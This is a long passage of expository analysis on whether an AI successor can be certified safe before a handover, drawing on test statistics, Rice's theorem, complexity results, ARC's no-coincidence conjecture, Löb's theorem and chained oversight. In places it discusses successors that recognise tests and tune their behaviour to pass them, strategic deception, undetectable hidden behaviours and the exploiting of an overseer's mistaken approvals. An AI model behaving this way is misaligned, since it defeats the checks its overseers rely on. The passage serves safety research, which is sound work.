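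### What a clean test record shows

Without a proof, one can at least test how often a system fails. If it fails in a fraction p of situations, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of passing 299 trials is just under 5%. After 299 trials without a failure, one can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, in the sense that a system with a higher rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time. In general, n trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

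| To show a failure rate below | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule, which statisticians have known since at least 1983, to safety tests of AI models. The largest of the eight test suites it covers has 2,100 prompts, so a perfect score shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 700. In Kaur's example, a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks an unsafe release is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay would need about three times as many trials as the table gives.

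A thousand copies of the successor could run three million one-minute trials in about two days. A person who spent five minutes judging each result would need 125 working years. An AI judge could be much faster, but the conclusion would be only as reliable as that judge.

Even a failure rate of one in a million actions may be too high, because a successor that took a billion actions would fail about a thousand times. To be 95% confident that the chance of any failure in a billion actions is below 1%, testers would need about 300 billion trials without a failure.

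The trials must also be independent. Many test prompts are variations on a few templates, and a model that passes one variation will probably pass the others. Kaur estimates that prompts in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, count as only about 29% as many independent prompts, so three million of them would count as fewer than 900,000.

#### Fixing flaws until new ones become rare

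Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) partly answer the objection that repeated fixing never ends. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, they ask how likely the next session is to reveal a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen.

In a simplified version of their method, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that this chance is below 10%. Every session without a new kind of failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1, and every session with one cuts it to a tenth. If the chance were exactly 10%, the game would be fair, because 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, and the gambler would have at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching $20. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence that the chance is below 10%. The fastest way to get there is 32 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure, close to the 30 that the 3/n rule suggests. Nobody knows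 beforehand when new failures will become rare, so Li and colleagues spread the stake over many starting times and bet sizes.

In a test on records of real work by AI coding agents, whose failures had been sorted into 538 categories, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Finding and fixing flaws can therefore establish a bound like this, which is much weaker than showing that no flaws remain. The guarantee also assumes that failures stay fixed once testers have dealt with them. But retraining a model to remove one flaw can change its behaviour elsewhere, which makes the earlier sessions weaker evidence about the retrained model.

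#### Tests that resemble the real thing

All these bounds apply only to situations like the ones in the tests. Kaur points out that a clean test record sets no limit on failures in actual use unless there is some reason to think that use resembles the tests. The system might fail only in situations that are very rare in the tests but very common in use.

Li and colleagues show how to correct for a known difference between the tests and actual use. If a type of task is ten times as common in use as in the tests, each new kind of failure on it counts ten times. This works only if there is a limit to how many times more common any type of task can be in use than in the tests. There is no such limit for a situation that occurs in use but never in the tests, and a handover creates such situations. Before the handover, the successor has never actually controlled the training of the next system,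 so nobody can have observed what it does with that control.

A system may also have been built to pass the test used to certify it. Zero-failure testing, an established method in mechanical and electrical engineering, certifies a system after a run of trials without failures. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers the possibility that developers have already tuned a system to pass such a test. A successor that could recognise tests might tune its own behaviour to pass them, and no number of trials without failures would expose this.

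Testers can do better than random trials by searching deliberately for bad behaviour. Suppose a search would expose nine out of ten systems with bad goals and wrongly accuse one in ten with good goals. If it finds nothing, the odds that the system has bad goals fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that if the harmful behaviour occurs once in a thousand prompts, an ordinary test would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. But to know that the search catches nine out of ten, testers must try it on systems they know have bad goals. If the successor is more capable than any earlier system, they have no such system of equal ability. The search would also be less informative than the calculation implies if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test.

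### Nobody has written down the goals

Proofs and tests both need a definition of failure. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth imagines shopping for the fridge that is best for him by his own long-term values, but he has no idea how to write a formula that picks it out. A perfect simulation of him would not help, because his long-term values differ from both what he says he values and what his choices suggest he values. If an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that a certain fridge was best, he could not tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were right.

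Wentworth concludes from this that the fridge problem is outside NP. A commenter corrects him by comparing it with counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. That problem is probably outside NP too, but trying every assignment would solve it, though slowly. Nobody can describe any method for solving the fridge problem, however slow. Complexity classes sort exactly stated problems, so they do not apply to the fridge problem, and neither side can settle the argument about goals by citing P and NP.

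People can state some narrower requirements exactly, for example that a system never sends data outside a certain network. Wentworth thinks people cannot safely leave alignment to AI systems if survival depends on even one property that is hard to check. His candidates are whether a system deceives strategically, whether it builds a child AI of its own, and whether it would apply words such as "human" and "dead" to new situations as people would.

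Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, replied that strategic deception covers many behaviours and that people can check for some of them. A third participant guessed that Xu would give this approach a better than 30% chance of keeping out the dangerous forms, and that Wentworth would give it less than 5%. But Xu called the chance "pretty low" with current understanding. He was more hopeful about using the detectable cases to learn how often a training process produces deceptive systems, and about not producing more of them until people understand the problem better, which requires developers who are willing to stop.

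### An honest successor may have no proof

Even if someone wrote the goals down, a successor that had them might be unable to prove that it did. Its good behaviour would depend on billions of numbers set by training, and reading them all would not reveal why they never lead to a bad action. Similarly, an honest official cannot prove that she would never take a bribe.

Some researchers hope that a weaker type of certificate exists. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it wants to use a mathematical explanation of how a neural network works to verify that the network will not behave dangerously in unforeseen situations. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives a reason to think such explanations exist. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that if something in mathematics looks like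 an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it.

ARC considers circuits that reversibly scramble a string of bits. For a 30-bit circuit, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled them at random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. About a thousand would do so, and the chance that none did would be roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. If a circuit nevertheless never maps an input ending in ten zeros to an output ending in ten zeros, its structure presumably explains why. ARC conjectures that a short certificate can always capture this explanation in a form that a fast verifier will accept.

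A claim about goals has the same form as "This circuit never does X", so the conjecture would be encouraging if true. But ARC gets short certificates by weakening the soundness requirement. The verifier has to reject only 99% of random circuits, whatever certificate comes with them. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP.

ARC also describes circuits that the verifier would have to accept on weak grounds. These circuits leave a third of the bits unchanged and scramble the rest with no visible pattern. About 37% of them have the property by chance. The verifier must accept these, and since it cannot distinguish them from the other 63%, it ought to accept them all. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that the conjecture, together with a further plausible assumption, implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself. But even if mistakes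 are very rare among random circuits, a successor is not a random circuit, and one with the wrong goals might be an exception by design. A short explanation could also exist without the successor or anyone else being able to find it.

### Could an AI system state the claim exactly?

An existing AI system may seem better placed than Wentworth with his fridge. Its goals, whatever they are, are somewhere in its neural network, and it could have a copy of that network. It could define acceptable behaviour as whatever its own network would approve of. The claim would then be that the network would approve of what the successor does in every situation up to a certain length. Both networks are precisely defined, so this claim is exact in a way that no claim about a person's values has been. The existing system could also run thousands of copies of itself to see how it would judge unusual situations.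 It might be able to use explanations that people could not follow. That would suit ARC, which does not think it safe to assume that people will understand the structures in a network that matter for safety.

But an exact claim can be the wrong one. The existing system's approval is not the same as its goals, just as a simulation of Wentworth would not reveal his long-term values. Its network will sometimes approve of a harmful action by mistake, and a more capable successor could find those mistakes and do harm while satisfying the definition. A successor with the right goals and better judgement would sometimes do good things that the existing system wrongly disapproved of, so the claim would be false of the successor people want. Both problems would occur more often as the capability gap widened. People would also face the original problem with the existing system, because they would need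 to know that its judgement matches their intentions in situations that nobody has tested.

Today's large models don't keep their goals in a separate component, such as a file that scores outcomes. If they did, certifying a successor's goals would be easier, because the successor could use the same file and the existing system could compare the two copies bit by bit. But the file would have to refer to things such as people, and a more capable successor might represent people differently, which is one of Wentworth's worries. Even an exact statement of the claim about the successor's goals would not prove it.

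### The premises each side needs

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thinks people should use AI systems for safety research even if checking is hard. He considers a case in which AI progress will continue whatever anyone does, and people who have systems twice as smart as themselves must align systems four times as smart. If the first systems are aligned, their help improves the odds, and if they are not, further research by people alone would probably not have changed much. Shah's argument does not depend on the slogan about checking, but it assumes that nobody can slow AI progress down. Someone who could delay the more capable systems would have a good reason to find out first whether the existing ones are aligned.

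Christiano's position needs more premises when applied to a handover. Someone able and willing to find the successor's serious flaws must look for them, and the judge must recognise those flaws when told about them. Developers must be able to keep rejecting successors until one is plainly acceptable, and such a successor must eventually arrive. People must be able to survive and correct any flaws that everyone misses.

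Wentworth needs to show that at least one property is both essential and hard to check, and that the successor, or the process that produces it, is likely to get that property wrong. He also has to assume that developers will not find a type of system that is easy to check and still capable enough to use. The claim that a successor has no flaws may be true and still very hard to prove, so being hard to certify is not in itself evidence that a successor has the wrong goals.

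## Theorems on the limits of certifying behaviour on every input

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it depends only on what a program outputs for each input. It therefore covers "never outputs the word LAUNCH" but not "has fewer than 1,000 lines", which concerns the program's text and can be checked by counting. Some researchers take the theorem to mean that nobody can certify a successor, since the worry about a successor is how it will behave.

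### What Rice's theorem rules out

Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever outputs LAUNCH. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M, discards M's output, and then outputs LAUNCH. The new program outputs LAUNCH if M halts, but never reaches that step if M runs forever. Checking the new program would therefore tell us whether M halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every M. For example, M might search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and halt if it finds one. The checker would then have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. The same construction works for any other property of behaviour, with a suitable program in place of the last line.

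The proof rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program. It does not rule out a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", or a proof about one particular program. Suppose all of a program's output passes through a filter that replaces any message not on an approved list with "no action", and LAUNCH is not on the list. Anyone who reads the filter can prove in a line or two that the program never outputs LAUNCH, even if the rest of the program is too complicated to understand.

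But the filter only prevents harm that shows in a single output. A successor might do harm through a series of messages, each approved by the filter, and the developers would need a different design and proof to prevent that.

### Finite systems and the cost of checking them

Rice's theorem does not apply to a neural network that takes inputs of a fixed length, because the network always finishes after the same number of operations. An AI agent that runs such a network repeatedly and keeps notes has no fixed number of steps, but its memory is finite. A machine with b bits of memory has at most 2ᵇ states, so if it runs without new input or randomness, it must halt or start repeating itself within that many steps. An algorithm could in principle check everything the machine will do, but the check could take too long to be practical, because even one kilobyte of memory allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states.

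Cleverer methods than trying every case often exist, but probably not for every network. A common component of neural networks, the ReLU unit, computes a weighted sum and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, or max(0, sum) for short. With 0 for false and 1 for true, one such unit can evaluate a clause like "x or not y or z":

1 − max(0, 1 − x − (1 − y) − z)

The clause is false only when x = 0, y = 1 and z = 0, and the expression is then 1 − max(0, 1) = 0. In every other case at least one of x, 1 − y and z equals 1, so the sum inside the brackets is zero or negative and the expression equals 1.

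Suppose a formula has 1,200 such clauses, all of which must be true. A network can give each clause its own unit, add up the 1,200 results and use one more unit to compute max(0, total − 1,199). Its output is 1 if every clause is true and 0 otherwise. This network of 1,201 units can therefore output 1 if and only if the formula has a satisfying assignment.

Allowing fractions as inputs doesn't make the question easier. For each input x between 0 and 1, the network can subtract x − max(0, 2x − 1) from the total. This penalty is zero only when x is 0 or 1, so the total can reach 1,200 only at a satisfying assignment.

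Satisfiability is NP-complete, meaning it is in NP and a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every other problem in NP. Deciding whether a network ever gives a forbidden output is therefore also NP-complete, with the offending input as the certificate. Deciding whether the network is safe, meaning that it never gives such an output, is coNP-complete. If NP and coNP differ, as most theorists believe, some safe networks have no short certificate of safety, whatever form the certificates take.

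This applies to the hardest networks, and the ones people build may be easier. Chip designers routinely solve satisfiability problems with millions of variables, because formulas from real designs have structure that a solver can exploit. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that proves properties of ReLU networks. They tried it on networks with 300 units each that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property was a bound on the network's score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Later tools handle considerably larger networks. For image classifiers, they typically check that no sufficiently small change to the pixels alters the classification. Both properties are inequalities between numbers, and no one can state "serves the intended goals" in that form.

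### A preprint on complexity barriers

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from this kind of hardness. Yao argues that as AI systems become more capable and can do more damage, society will demand ever lower error rates, until nobody can verify that a system meets them. Developers would then have to limit what their systems can do, accept risks they cannot measure, or find an approach to safety that does not depend on verification.

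The central theorem uses a construction like the one above. Given a formula with m variables, Yao imagines a system that acts safely on an input if the formula is true for that input and unsafely otherwise. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is always true, which is coNP-complete to decide. This part follows from known results. A formula that is false for just one of its 2ᵐ inputs gives an error rate of 2⁻ᵐ, so the proof works only if the tolerated error rate is below 2⁻ᵐ.

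Yao's summary nevertheless applies the result to practical thresholds such as one error in a million. At that threshold, the proof covers only formulas with at most 19 variables, and a computer can try all 524,288 inputs almost instantly. With 300 variables, the tolerated error rate would have to be below about 10⁻⁹⁰. By comparison, a billion systems each making a billion decisions a second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than 10³⁶. Deciding exactly whether an error rate is above one in a million can still be hard, but about three million random trials without an error give good evidence that it isn't.

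Yao replies that a capable system with the wrong goals will seek out the rare situations where safeguards fail, so only the worst case matters. This is a good reason to demand safe behaviour on every input, but it doesn't show that checking for it will be hard. In complexity theory, the "worst case" is the hardest network to check, while a developer only has to check the one it has trained. The theorem does not establish whether that network is very hard to check or far easier than the worst case, as it may be, especially if the developer chose its design with checking in mind. Someone could also make it hard to check on purpose, since under standard cryptographic assumptions some hidden behaviours provably cannot be detected by any efficient test.

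#### How rare are safe systems?

Several of Yao's other theorems depend on the definitions. According to one, the share of safe systems is no more than 2 to the power −2ᵐ, which for m = 10, or 1,024 inputs, is about 10⁻³⁰⁸. The proof assumes that exactly one of all the functions from inputs to outputs is safe. If instead each input allows two possible outputs and only one input has a forbidden output, half of all the functions are safe. The share would not matter much anyway, because developers do not pick systems at random. Pocket calculators add correctly, for example, even though almost no function from pairs of numbers to numbers gives their sum.

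Another theorem holds that the safe settings of a ReLU network's weights have measure zero, meaning that a random choice of weights has zero probability of being safe. A network with a single weight is a counterexample. Suppose it outputs max(0, wx) for inputs x from 0 to 1, and any output above 1 is unsafe. Every w from 0 to 1 is then safe, so a random w between 0 and 2 is safe half the time. The proof claims that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can always use up the network's margin of safety, which contradicts its own assumption that the margin changes continuously. Yao's own simulation doesn't fit the claim well either, since 0.372% of its 50,000 random linear systems had a hazard rate below the chosen limit.

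Yao also claims that for any list of alignment techniques there is a system that none of them can make safe. This is false as stated, because the theorem defines a technique as any algorithm that takes a system and returns a modified one. One such algorithm replaces every system with one that does nothing, which is safe but useless. A correct version of the theorem would have to require that techniques preserve what the system can do, and it would then be about whether a system can be made safe without losing capability.

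### A preprint on systems that change and the regress of supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that only narrow AI can have a lasting certificate of safety. The argument begins with Rice's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Under Gödel's theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. Both theorems are established and imply that no verifier can be right about every possible program and always reach a verdict, but neither implies that a particular safety claim is unprovable.

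In 2025, Melo and colleagues proposed avoiding Rice's theorem by building only AI systems that are certain to halt. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can then settle whether one finite system is safe, but objects that a guarantee must cover every finite machine the system might later turn itself into. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in all finite structures. But the theorem applies only if there is no limit on the structures' size. If the successor has a fixed memory limit, it can become only one of finitely many machines, and the difficulty is again the time it would take to check them all.

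#### Safety after an update

The main new result concerns systems that modify themselves. Gumbau Mezquita treats an update as a rule that turns each program into its next version, and assumes that the update makes at least one safe program unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita then proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update preserves its safety status, by applying Rice's theorem to the property "safe after the update if and only if safe before".

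The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out a lasting safety certificate for a particular program whose behaviour is still changing. So the preprint is wrong to conclude from it that a system's safety can have a lasting certificate only once its behaviour has stopped changing. Suppose a program counts as safe if it prints a number other than 0 on every input, and each update adds 1 to the number it prints, except that 1 becomes 0 and 0 stays 0. A program that always prints 1 is safe today and unsafe after the next update, so the assumption holds. A program that always prints 2 will print 3 after the next update, then 4, and so on. Its output changes with every update, but one can prove in a line that it will never print 0.

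#### Verifiers that can only test

In a later part of the argument, Gumbau Mezquita defines a verifier that sees only a system's outputs for a finite set of inputs, and cannot read the code or receive a proof. It is easy to construct a system that deceives this verifier forever, since the system can behave well on those inputs and badly on all others. Gumbau Mezquita proves that every verifier of this kind accepts such a system, provided it never rejects a system whose observed outputs are all correct. This is right as a statement about testing, and it agrees with the statistics of clean test records.

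But Gumbau Mezquita also claims that every verifier that finishes in finite time must work this way, since nobody can inspect infinitely many outputs. In the LAUNCH example, someone who reads the filter finishes in finite time and still covers every input, because the proof is about the filter, which every output passes through. The sum-check verifier does not fit the definition either, because it questions a prover instead of sampling cases.

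#### Who checks the supervisor?

The argument about supervisors relies on this definition. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor weaker than the system it checks sees only part of that system's behaviour, so it will miss some harmful change. If the supervisor is strong enough to see everything, it is itself a general AI and needs its own supervisor, which needs another, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita explicitly applies this argument to debate and other proposals for supervising strong systems with weaker ones.

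The claim about weak supervisors fails for any verifier that can read code or question a prover. The claim about strong ones assumes that each supervisor keeps modifying itself in a way that could make it unsafe. People could freeze the existing system while it checks its successor, and the theorem would not apply. Someone would still have to establish that the frozen system is trustworthy and good at its job. That problem concerns the first system in the chain, and no theorem in the preprint rules out solving it by other means. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that whether any actual system fails is an empirical question.

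### The no-coincidence conjecture

If some safe systems have no short proof, they might still have the weaker kind of certificate that the Alignment Research Center hopes to find. Its computational no-coincidence conjecture concerns reversible circuits like the 30-bit one described earlier, but with 3n bits. Such a circuit has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier that receives a circuit and a string of advice and meets two conditions:

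- for every circuit with property P, some advice of length polynomial in the size of the circuit makes the verifier accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes it accept.

A random circuit here has n² layers of n gates each. Every gate applies one of the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits, chosen at random, and the wiring between layers is also random.

If such a circuit scrambled its inputs perfectly at random, it would have property P with probability about e^(−2ⁿ). For n = 20 that is roughly 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰, and there are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits of this size, so one would not expect any of them to have the property by luck. Yet some circuits do have it. One example is a circuit that flips every bit, which obviously has the property because it turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones.

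#### Why the conjecture asks for only 99%

Proving that a circuit has property P is as hard as proving that a formula has no satisfying assignment. For any formula, there is a reversible circuit whose input is three blocks of n bits, the first of which represents an assignment. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the circuit leaves everything unchanged, and otherwise it flips every bit of the last block. A last block of zeros then stays all zeros exactly when the assignment is satisfying, so the circuit has property P exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment. A verifier that was right about all circuits would therefore provide short certificates for every coNP claim, which is why the 100% version amounts to NP = coNP.

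The 99% version of the conjecture is much weaker. In a discussion of it, ARC researchers explained that the verifier only has to detect some structure that a random circuit would lack and that could be responsible for the property. For example, it could accept any circuit with an unusual mix of gates. This makes the conjecture more plausible but less useful for certification, because a trained network is also full of structure.

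#### Arguments for and against

ARC's evidence is mostly the intuition that something this unlikely needs a reason. Its researchers also generated small random circuits with property P and could immediately see the reason in each, but this may not hold for large circuits.

One critic in the same discussion cited Stephen Wolfram's view that most truths about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running the program. An ARC researcher replied that the conjecture allows for many unexplained facts. Ten bits can specify 1,024 different statements, and if each had a 1% chance of being true, about ten would be true for no particular reason. The conjecture concerns only properties so improbable that, among all the circuits one could describe, none would be expected to have them by chance. The critic was not persuaded and answered that any system of explanations, like any system of proofs,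 will leave out some truths.

#### Where the conjecture stands

ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and published it in February 2025, and nobody appears to have proved or refuted it since. ARC reports that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* leans the same way, but points out that a refutation would be very hard to find. If NP and coNP were equal, a verifier that is always right would exist and the conjecture would be true. Refuting it would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P and NP differ. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by sheer luck. ARC still thinks it realistic to find a specific verifier that probably works, even if no one can prove that it does. *Wide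 Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) brings the question closer to AI by considering neural networks instead of circuits.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had not worked directly on the conjecture for some time before publishing it. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), it has since concentrated on the more concrete goal of predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling can. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, describes an early success with a simple type of network with random weights. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of such a network by reading its weights, and on average it reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling does. ARC hopes to estimate in the same way how often a trained system would cause a catastrophe, without having to observe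 one. This would give a probability of failure, which is weaker than a guarantee for every input but possibly far more than testing can offer.

Trained networks differ from random ones, so the algorithm would need advice about the structure that training creates. The researcher writes that ARC does not yet have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". ARC wants to record the structure as it forms during training, since it may be impossible to recover from the finished network. The method would also need a mathematical function that scores how good an output is, and the researcher says ARC has spent very little time on this recently.

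## Whether an AI could trust a successor by proof or by small steps

Approving a successor usually means approving its choice of the next successor too, since the new system takes over the work of building AI systems. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied whether mathematical proof could justify each approval in such a chain. They imagined an agent that approves a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be good. This agent cannot approve even an exact copy of itself.

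### An agent that acts only on proofs

The agent reasons in a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. It takes an action only after proving in T that the action is good, according to an exact definition it was given. Building a successor counts as an action. The successor also reasons in T and acts only on its own proofs.

A successor is useful because it will think of things the agent has not, so Yudkowsky and Herreshoff require the agent to approve the successor without predicting its actions. The agent therefore cannot check each action in turn and needs a general argument: for every action the successor takes, T proves that the action is good, and whatever T proves is true, so every action the successor takes is good. The first premise follows from the successor's design. The agent must prove the second premise in T, but a theorem Martin Löb published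 in 1955 shows that it cannot.

#### Löb's theorem

□P means "T proves P". Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if □P, then P" for some statement P, then T proves P. The proof uses Gödel's method for constructing self-referential statements to build a statement L that T proves equivalent to "if □L, then P".

Now suppose T proves "if □P, then P". One can then reason in T as follows:

1. Assume □L. T can check its own proofs, so it also proves □L. Since L amounts to "if □L, then P", T can combine the two and prove P. So if □L, then □P.
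2. By the supposition, if □P, then P. So if □L, then P.
3. Step 2 is the statement L, so T has now proved L.
4. Since T has proved L, it can also prove □L, and with step 2 it proves P.

A consistent theory cannot prove "0 = 1", so it cannot prove "if □(0 = 1), then 0 = 1" either. A theory that proved "if □P, then P" for every statement P would prove every statement, including "this action is good" for every action, so an agent that relied on it would approve any action.

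The Löbian obstacle arises even with a single successor whose design the agent fully understands, whereas Rice's theorem concerns checkers that must handle every possible program. The obstacle is not evidence that the successor is unsafe. The people who built the agent may have excellent reasons to believe that whatever T proves is true, but the agent cannot prove this in T.

### Giving each successor a weaker theory

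An agent that reasons in a stronger theory can trust a weaker one. Given a theory T₀, we can form T₁ by adding axioms which state that whatever T₀ proves is true, then form T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on up to T₂₀. An agent that reasons in T₂₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₁₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₁₈. After twenty handovers, the current agent reasons in T₀ and cannot approve any successor that acts on its own proofs in T₀.

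Each successor in the chain can also prove less than its predecessor, because T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent and T₀ does not. Even with a faster computer and a much longer search for proofs, the successor would have to reject some actions that its predecessor could have justified. One would expect a more capable system to accept new mathematical principles over time, but an agent confined to the old ones cannot prove that the new ones are safe to rely on.

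### Approving proofs as they arrive

The obstacle appears only when the agent tries to approve all of the successor's future proofs at once. Suppose the existing agent keeps running and the successor must submit a proof before each action. The agent checks the proof line by line. If every step is valid, the agent has itself proved in T that the action is good, without needing the claim that everything T proves is true. But this check, like any check on single actions, ends when the existing agent hands over control, and it cannot cover actions for which no proof exists.

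*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) describes a way to keep some of the benefit after a handover. In the post, a program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. The aim is for every program in the chain of successors to accept the chocolate.

A natural rule is to accept a successor only if T proves that it, and every chain of successors starting from it, will accept the chocolate. The program then can't accept a copy of itself, because it would have to prove that whatever passes its own test is safe. This includes proving that "if T proves that a chocolate-refusing program is safe, then the program is safe". Since T can prove that such a program is unsafe, T would be proving its own consistency, which Löb's theorem rules out.

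Payor therefore changes the definition of a good program. A program is now good if it accepts the chocolate and accepts a successor only when T proves that the successor is good in this same sense. The program's new rule is to accept exactly those successors that T proves good. A copy of the program accepts the chocolate and follows this rule, so it meets the definition. T can prove this in one line without assuming that whatever T proves is true, so the program can accept its copy. It can also accept a program that follows the original rule.

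The program proves less than people wanted. It proves that each successor will come with a proof, but to conclude that the whole chain will accept the chocolate, someone must also believe that T's proofs are true. The builders can believe this even though the program cannot prove it. Payor notes that someone suggested the same fix 13 years earlier, and calls it brittle. For example, it fails with a successor that looks for a proof that a proof exists, even though such a successor would be safe if T's proofs are true. The fix also depends on each program choosing successors by searching for proofs, which today's neural networks do not do.

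### Agents that weigh probabilities

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can compare the average result of leaving its successor's choices alone with the average result of changing them, so it doesn't have to prove that each choice is good.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent as trusting another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them trusts its later selves to keep them.

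An agent may distrust its later self even when both have the same goals. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that is sure to pay gains $45 on average. Under most standard decision theories, however, an agent that has already seen heads should keep its $10, because paying no longer benefits it. Before the toss, an agent following such a theory would want to rewrite itself to pay on heads.

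Demski and colleagues therefore study updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to before seeing anything. They first prove that an agent has no reason to modify itself if it chooses its responses to all possible situations in one calculation. For every plan that involves self-modification, another plan leads to the same behaviour without it, and the two are equally good if results depend only on behaviour. The proof is simple, but it does not answer the question that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff raised, because this agent already knows everything its later self will do.

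A more realistic agent chooses one response at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice and loses its memory of the first choice in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance that its other choice is red is more than two in three, it does better on average by pressing red, and it may end up with $5 instead of $10. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself, so the theorem must assume that these coordination failures do not happen. It also assumes that each modification changes only one response and cannot cause further modifications.

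Under the most demanding assumption, the agent need not know which action its later self will choose, but it must rate that action at least as highly as it would if it did know. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The follow-up notes, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, consider the case where the estimate is too low by some amount ε. No modification then looks better than the best unmodified action by more than ε, so the error carries over without growing. The agent still has to learn to estimate well enough for ε to shrink towards zero.

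These theorems offer little help with a newly trained successor, because they assume the agent is certain that its later choices will come from the same decision procedure and serve the same utility function. An existing AI system would have to find out whether this is true of its successor, which is most of the work of goal certification. Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and say that such theorems are still far from yielding significant practical advice.

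In practice, self-modifying programs rely on tests. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, studies coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier work mostly continued from the versions that scored highest on programming benchmarks, assuming those would also produce the best further improvements. Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between a version's score and its potential for further improvement. A clean safety record might be just as poor a guide to the goals of later generations, although they did not test that.

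### A chain of small steps

Some researchers hope to avoid the need for proof by keeping each step small. This idea came up in 2025 in the debate over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. A critic replied that each generation only has to align a slightly more capable successor, so no system ever has to align one vastly smarter than itself. The critic added that as AI systems do more work that is hard to evaluate, they can also put more work into evaluating it.

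On this view, people would have to align only the first system. That system would not need to be much smarter than people or do much more work than they can evaluate. The critic suggests starting with an agent that people can trust with research projects lasting about a year. If superintelligent systems were building enormous structures in space in 2035, people could not check the work, but slightly weaker systems could, and even weaker systems would have checked those systems.

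Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated a version of this plan in their book. They argue that an AI system able to solve the alignment problem would have to be smarter than humanity's greatest geniuses, and that nobody should build or trust such a system before the problem is solved. They think a human-level system could not solve it and, if honest, would say so. The critic doubts that genius is necessary, because thousands of copies of the year-long research agent could work together. If each copy were as trustworthy as a good human researcher, the critic sees no obvious reason for the group to seize power.

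Neither side can settle this by pointing to the size of the steps, because it matters what changes from one step to the next. One commenter objected that if alignment means learning to handle thousands of awkward cases correctly, success at one level may not carry over to the next. A reliable way to stop a model from making up facts probably wouldn't do much to stop it from flattering its users. The commenter also compared the plan to computer security, where programmers fix holes but new features keep creating others, so the number does not steadily fall to zero. Experiments on chained oversight can measure how well some of these steps work with present systems.

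### How errors add up over generations

Suppose each system in a chain has a 1% chance of approving a successor with the wrong goals, and the errors are independent. The chance that the first 20 approvals are all right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance that at least one is wrong.

| Chance of a wrong approval per generation | After 10 generations | After 20 generations | After 100 generations |
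|---|---|---|---|
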